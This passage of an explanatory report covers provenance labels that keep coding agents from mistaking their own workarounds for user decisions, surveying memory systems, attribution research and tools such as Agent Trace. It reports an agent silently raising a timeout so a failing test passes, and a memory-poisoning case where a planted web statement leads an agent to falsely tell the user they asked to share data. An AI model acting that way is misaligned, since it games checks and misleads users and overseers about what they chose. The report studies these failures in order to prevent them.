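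These results limit the claim about entrenchment. An agent's working code does not seem to hinder the next agent merely because an agent wrote it. But such a study would count the checkout timeout as working code, because it passes its test. The problem is how long a customer waits, which no test in the project checks, so the comparison by Pan and colleagues can't show how much entrenched workarounds like this one harm users.

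### Whether it would help to know the true author

If the agent can see from a record that it wrote the 60-second value itself, it has no reason to treat that value as the user's wish. But it may also judge the value less critically, because models can be lenient towards their own mistakes.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this leniency by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. Most of the errors were in arithmetic or longer mathematical solutions. He defined the blind spot as

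1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

In 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own answer than for the same errors in the user's message. A model that recovered from 60% of errors in the user's message would, with this average blind spot, recover from only about 21% of them in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct themselves but didn't.

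The effect may be much smaller in practice. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as coming from outside. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He limits his claim to the role under which an error appears, not its authorship, because his design always changes the error's role and its position in the conversation together.

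Tsui's results may not mean that misattribution would make an agent examine the timeout more critically. Tsui's questions had right answers, so a model could correct the user without going against anything the user wanted. A timeout is partly a matter of preference, so an agent that thinks the user chose 60 seconds may see nothing to correct.

Some evidence suggests that models are lenient toward their own code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code changes for real software issues. When a change appeared in a user message, a working one scored higher than a failing one 99% of the time. The rate fell to 92% when the change was in the model's own earlier turn, mainly because the model rated its failing changes too highly. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

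The evidence that agents defer to users about code is harder to interpret. XYEval compared a user's wrong suggestion with no suggestion, so the same advice from another source might have misled agents just as much. SWE-Touch found no clear effect of telling agents that a bad edit was the user's. Tang and colleagues found that agents often break users' explicit constraints, which is also evidence against simple obedience.

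For code, the evidence therefore supports leniency better than deference, but only for work in the model's own turn of a conversation. In a new session, the agent reads the timeout from a file, and none of these experiments tested whether an agent would keep the same setting more often if it were attributed to the user rather than to the agent. Since written statements of authorship did little to make models lenient, labelling the 60 seconds as the agent's guess probably carries little risk. The label would mainly help by preventing an agent from keeping the number in the mistaken belief that the user chose it. Models recognised their own code poorly in the tests by Barkhordar and Thapa, so someone has to record the author when the agent makes the change.

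## Labelling who made what, and on whose authority

When an agent raises a timeout from 5 to 60 seconds, the agent or its harness can label the new value with its provenance, meaning where it came from and on what basis. The evidence that such labels prevent misattribution is indirect. Researchers have tested them mostly on long conversations. Toolmakers have documented what their tools record about code, but none of the tests below had a coding agent return to a workaround it had forgotten.

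### The fields of a useful label

A full label for the checkout timeout might look like this:

| Field | Label | What an agent in the second session can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Checkout timeout, changed from 5 to 60 seconds | What the value was before |
| Author | Agent | The value is little or no evidence of what the user wants |
| Basis | Workaround, made after the request "make the failing checkout test pass" | The user's request did not mention a timeout |
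| Endorsement | None; the agent did not tell the user | There is no approval to respect |
| Purpose | To let the test pass although the payment service takes longer than 5 seconds | Going back to 5 seconds may break the test |
| Condition for removal | The payment service answers within 5 seconds, or the user sets a limit | When the workaround can go |
| Session | "checkout-test", edit 12 | Where to find the full exchange |
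| Date | 3 March 2026 | How old the information is |

The basis can be the user's quoted words, an inference or a workaround. An inference should list the observations behind it. For example, "the user prefers long timeouts" would have to cite two timeouts that the agent chose itself. An empty endorsement field should mean "unknown" rather than "none", because someone has to check before recording that there was no endorsement.

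In the second session, the user asks for checkout to fail fast. The agent opens the checkout code, and the harness shows the label beside the timeout. The agent can see that the user never asked for 60 seconds, so it has no reason to build a new check around that number. It can also tell from the purpose field that it shouldn't simply restore the old value. It tries 10 seconds, finds that the test still passes, and writes: "I raised this timeout to 60 seconds earlier to get a test to pass, and have now lowered it to 10. Is 10 seconds how long a customer should wait?" If the user says yes, the agent adds a new entry with the question and the answer.

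### Who should write the label, and when

The best time to write the label is when the agent makes the change, because its input still contains the user's request, the old value and the failing test. Later, its input may contain only a summary or the number with no explanation.

The harness's records are usually more reliable than the agent's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and classifies records by how they are made. The harness writes "instrumented" records as events happen. A person or a model works out "inferred" records afterwards. The agent supplies "declared" records about itself, such as citations. These are the weakest, because a citation may not support the claim it accompanies. The paper treats a model's written reasoning the same way, since a model can act on a memory entry it never mentions.

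For the timeout, the harness can fill in the author, the old value, the session and the date, because it carried out the edit. It can also copy the user's request word for word. Only the agent can explain the purpose of the change and say that it is a workaround, so those fields remain the agent's own declarations. Whether the user endorsed the change is a matter of judgement, since "sounds good" may or may not be an answer to a question about the timeout. The cautious option is to store the agent's question next to the user's reply and let later readers judge.

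The harness should also keep the original label where the agent can't edit it. If the label is in an ordinary notes file, a later edit could erase who made the choice and why. Wang and colleagues found no reports that the tracing systems they compared protect their records from later changes.

### Labels in an agent's memory

In May, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, presented MEMIR, a memory system that draws on the psychology of source monitoring. Most memory systems store what people said, clues for finding it and conclusions drawn from it as the same kind of text. MEMIR keeps them in separate entries:

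- Evidence entries hold passages from the conversation, word for word.
- Cue entries hold names, times and topics that help the system find things. The system can't use them as facts.
- Claim entries state facts. A language model writes them, and each must link to at least one evidence entry.

To answer a question, MEMIR searches the entries by keyword and by meaning. It then replaces each result with its linked claims and drops results that have none. A ranking model and a language model choose a handful of claims, which go to the answering model with their evidence and dates. The answering model is instructed to reply "insufficient evidence" if the claims don't settle the question. In one example, the memory contained a plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. MEMIR used the later claim for the answer and kept the earlier one only as history.

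Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. It averaged 48.26, against 40.68 for the next best system, SimpleMem. Its largest leads over the best competitor were in declining to answer when the memory held no answer (37.5 against 25.0) and in handling contradictions (32.3 against 20.6). Both skills matter for misattribution, though scores below 40 leave much room for error. On another benchmark, two older systems did better than MEMIR on questions that combine several facts. MEMIR also needs extra computation to write its entries.

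These tests used conversation rather than code. A link to verbatim text shows only that somebody wrote the words. If the agent had remarked that "checkout needs 60 seconds", a claim could link to that sentence and satisfy the rule. Preventing misattribution would also require each evidence entry to record the speaker, and a later reader to use that information.

The rules in *Stored Is Not Supported*, from September, directly address who made a statement. In the paper's example, an agent reads a web page containing a planted statement that the user likes to share data publicly. A model copies this into the user's profile while tidying the agent's memory, and in a later session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

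To prevent this, the system gives every entry a type. Grounded entries are events the system observed, or reports from a person whose message it can authenticate. Derived entries are calculations and interpretations that keep links to their sources. Unverified entries include a model's guesses and text that nobody has checked. An entry that depends on anything unverified can never become grounded, however often the agent rewrites it, so the agent's guess that the user prefers long timeouts would never be recorded as something the user said. Entries also have a period of validity and a scope, so permission given for a software task doesn't extend to a financial audit.

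A separate checker examines each message before the agent sends it. For each statement about the user, the checker looks for a current, supported entry that matches. It would find no match for "This preserves your 60-second setting", so it would block the sentence or have the agent revise it.

The paper tests the rules on 24 handwritten cases: 19 where the system should block or qualify a statement, and five where it should let the statement through. A rule that accepted everything in memory released all 19 unsafe statements. A rule that checked only source tags released 18, because a tag doesn't show whether two records share an origin, whether a permission has expired or whether the user has since changed their mind. The full rules blocked 17, turned the other two into reports of a conflict, and let all five legitimate statements through.

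This shows that the program follows its own rules on cases written to test them. The tests didn't use a language model, and the program can't yet pick out claims from ordinary prose, which is probably the hardest step. Some cases required two independent sources, which makes sense for a doubtful fact but would be a poor rule for instructions, because a user who says "ten seconds at most" once has made a decision.

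### Reconstructing a missing label

If nobody labelled a statement, a program can try to work out afterwards where it came from. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs beside an agent and compares each sentence the agent writes with the agent's inputs. It finds the passage in each input document that is closest in meaning to the sentence, then credits the document with the best match. The closer the match, the higher the confidence, and the program credits the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's message and 28% to the model.

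The researchers tested the method on answers to ten Chinese questions that required web pages. It identified the right type of source (the user, the web or the model) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on the model that wrote the answers. When they joined the cases into longer sessions, accuracy fell to between 55% and 63%. The method often confused the user's question with text from the web, and its confidence was a poor guide to the right type of source. An agent that relied on it could therefore credit the user with text from elsewhere, which is the mistake labels are meant to prevent.

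LMLineage is more useful for finding things to check. After an agent drafted a summary of a session for its memory, the program showed that several sentences came from the system prompt, so someone could delete them without losing anything the user had said. It might also trace "the user's 60-second setting" to the project notes instead of a user message. A person would still have to find out who wrote the notes, unless the notes already had a label.

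### Labels in code

In Git, the simplest label is a commit trailer, a line at the end of a commit message with a name and a value, such as Claude Code's co-author line. GitHub's cloud agent makes Copilot the author of its commits and lists the person who started the task as co-author. In March 2026, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* announced that each commit message now also has an Agent-Logs-Url trailer, which links to the session logs. According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, those logs include the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, and GitHub signs the commits.

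With this link, a later agent that has access to the logs could find out why the timeout changed. But it shouldn't treat the co-author line as approval, because the person named there asked for the work but may never have seen the 60-second value.

A trailer covers a whole commit, which may contain hundreds of lines. In January, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposed a common format for recording who wrote each range of lines. A record lists files and line numbers and gives the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation. To look up a line, a tool uses git blame to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the range that includes the line in that commit's record. Code that an agent produces by running a script should count as the agent's. The tool call doesn't show what the script changed, so Cursor suggests comparing the files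 before and after it runs.

The format is at an early stage. In November, as in January, it was a request for comments at version 0.1.0. Its formal definition accepts only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the specification's own examples, which use 0.1.0. The specification also leaves open where to store the records and how to handle merging branches or rebasing (rewriting a series of commits onto a new starting point).

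Its supporters include Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode, according to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026). In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and rated it "Assess". Working code also exists. Cursor provides an example for its own editor and Claude Code, and *agent-trace CLI* records changes on the user's computer and can share them through Git. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a version for another version-control system.

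Git AI is a separate tool that also backs Agent Trace, and its website says it is now part of OpenAI. It relies on agents to report each time they write code or change files with a script, rather than guessing from the style of the code. It treats the user's edits between agent runs as human work. When the user commits, Git AI attaches the line numbers and sessions as a Git note, which is extra text stored alongside the commit. Another tool, *agentdiff*, adds an excerpt from the prompt and signs each record.

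These tools mostly record the author, session and date. Agent Trace has no dedicated field for the basis of a change, the user's endorsement, its purpose or the condition for removing it. A company could put these in the format's free-form metadata, but other tools wouldn't look for them there. The linked conversation may contain the same information, but finding it takes more reading. con/serve's *Git AI* suggests that a team could combine line-level records with a tool that preserves the reasoning from each session, such as git-memento or Entire.io. For the timeout, a reader could then follow the line record to the session and see that the user had asked only for a passing test.

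### Where labels go wrong

Mixed authorship needs a more detailed label than "mixed", which in Agent Trace covers both an agent's code that a person edited and a person's code that an agent edited. If the user has changed only the number of test orders in seed_orders.py, a "mixed" label on the whole file would hide that choice. Labelling ranges of lines separately would mark that one line as human and the rest as the agent's. But a single line can also be mixed. If the user changes the agent's "timeout = 60" to "timeout = 45", only the number is the user's. A label on the value itself, with its changes listed in order, would record this.

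If the user later approves the 60-second timeout, the label should record the approval and still name the agent as author. It should record "Fine, 60 for now" as temporary acceptance, along with the question that prompted it. If the agent had asked "60 seconds is your own requirement; shall I keep it?", the stored question would show that the approval was based on a mistake.

Code can lose its label when it is copied or moved. An older Git AI page lists pasted code and moved files among the cases where the tool loses track of the author, although the developers were working on this and may have fixed it. Agent Trace can store a hash, a short value computed from the text, so that tools can recognise moved lines. But a hash can't distinguish an agent's "timeout = 60" from the same line typed by the user in another file. When someone copies a labelled setting, the copy can keep the author label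 but shouldn't keep the user's endorsement, because the user approved the setting only for its original use.

A formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, can do more damage. The same page warned that formatters could cause an agent's lines to be labelled as human, so the label itself would cause the misattribution. With Agent Trace, the search through git blame may stop at the formatter's commit, and the tidied text no longer matches the old hash. The metadata can list formatters that ran on the code, which would help a reader understand why the match failed. Rebases are less of a problem for Git AI, which since version 1.0 has rebuilt the authorship record commit by commit and matched code that someone reordered or adjusted. When a search fails, a tool should report "unknown", because "human" would make an agent's guess look like the user's decision.

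The agent can also write a false label, such as "basis: the user asked for a 60-second timeout". If the basis field requires a quotation, the harness can search the user's messages for it and reject the label if the quotation isn't there. This check won't catch a real quotation that doesn't support the claim. For example, the user did say "Make the failing checkout test pass", and an agent could cite that as a request for a longer timeout.

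The earlier Bayes example shows how accurate labels need to be. The chance that the user wants 60 seconds was 0.87 if the user wrote the value and 0.30 if the agent guessed it. Let x be the chance that a label naming the user as author is right. The chance that the user wants 60 seconds is then

0.87x + 0.30(1 − x)

With the invented numbers used earlier, the agent should keep the setting without asking only if this value is above about 0.83, which requires x to be at least 0.93. If one such label in ten is wrong, the agent should still ask. A record written by the harness could plausibly reach 0.93. LMLineage's accuracy of 66% to 79% suggests that reconstructed labels would fall well short, although it is a different measure on a different task.

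Finally, a label can become outdated. The payment service may get faster while the label still gives its slowness as the reason for the timeout. A program could test the service's speed regularly and tell the agent when the workaround is no longer necessary. Preferences are harder to test, so the memory has to record when a newer entry replaces an older one.

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, propose a system that keeps one current value for each fact and stores the old ones with a status such as superseded, contradicted or revoked. If two messages conflict and neither clearly takes precedence, the system marks the value as contested until a later message settles it. In their example, a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, and the user later calls the increase a mistake. Because the system recorded that $50,000 replaced $30,000, it can restore the earlier value.

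Dropping superseded messages reduced outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9% on questions about facts that had changed. In a separate test of retractions, the system recovered the earlier value every time, while a memory that overwrites old values never did. These tests didn't involve code either. The system uses order of arrival to decide which value replaces which, so a coding agent would need a further rule to prevent its own later workaround from replacing the user's words.

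### Do labels take too much space, and do agents use them?

The timeout label is roughly 100 tokens long. In a project with 300 such labels, loading them all would take about 30,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the task. But an agent can load a short version, such as "60 s (agent's workaround, user not asked)", and open the full label only when it needs to change the timeout.

In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on questions about long conversations. Their system stores short summaries with links to the original pages, and a small model decides whether the summaries are enough. The system opened the original pages for 39% of questions.

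| What the system read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Summaries, and originals when needed, without links | 83.6% |
| Summaries, and originals when needed, with links | 85.1% |
| Originals every time | 87.3% |

The linked version used 54.1% fewer input tokens than reading the originals every time, or about 46% fewer counting the small model's own input. The links added only 1.5 points. The small model recognised only 71.7% of the questions that needed the originals, so it would be risky to keep crucial information behind a link. For the timeout, the short version has to include both the author and the lack of endorsement. The purpose and session can stay behind the link.

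The other objection is that agents may ignore labels. Whether they do depends on the model. In the study of personal assistants by Chen and colleagues, telling the models whether the user had accepted each proposal helped two of them but hardly helped a third.

The methods differ in what researchers have shown them to do:

| Method | Demonstrated effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stating whether the user accepted a proposal | More correct decisions in two of three models | Personal assistants |
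| MEMIR | Better answers than other memory systems | Long conversations |
| *Memory of Memory* | Fewer outdated answers | Long conversations |
| Links from summaries to originals | Slightly more correct answers | Long conversations |
| *Stored Is Not Supported* | Blocks or qualifies unsupported statements | Handwritten cases, with no language model |
| LMLineage | Identifies a likely source, with frequent errors | Answers to web questions |
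| Commit trailers, Agent Trace and Git AI | Record who wrote the code or link to the session | Software projects |

The MEMIR result comes from comparing whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from tying claims to evidence. The code tools are the only ones in the table that developers already use on real projects. But GitHub presents its links as an aid to code review and audits, and Agent Trace is a data format, so neither shows that agents with access to these records make fewer mistakes about what the user chose.

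A harness could check the labels itself instead of relying on the agent to read them. It could search each outgoing message for phrases such as "your setting" or "as you asked", look up the item's label, and return the message to the agent if the label contains no words from the user. A fixed list of phrases would miss many claims, and it wouldn't catch an agent that builds on the 60 seconds without mentioning it. To cover that case, the harness would have to show the label whenever the agent opens or edits the line.
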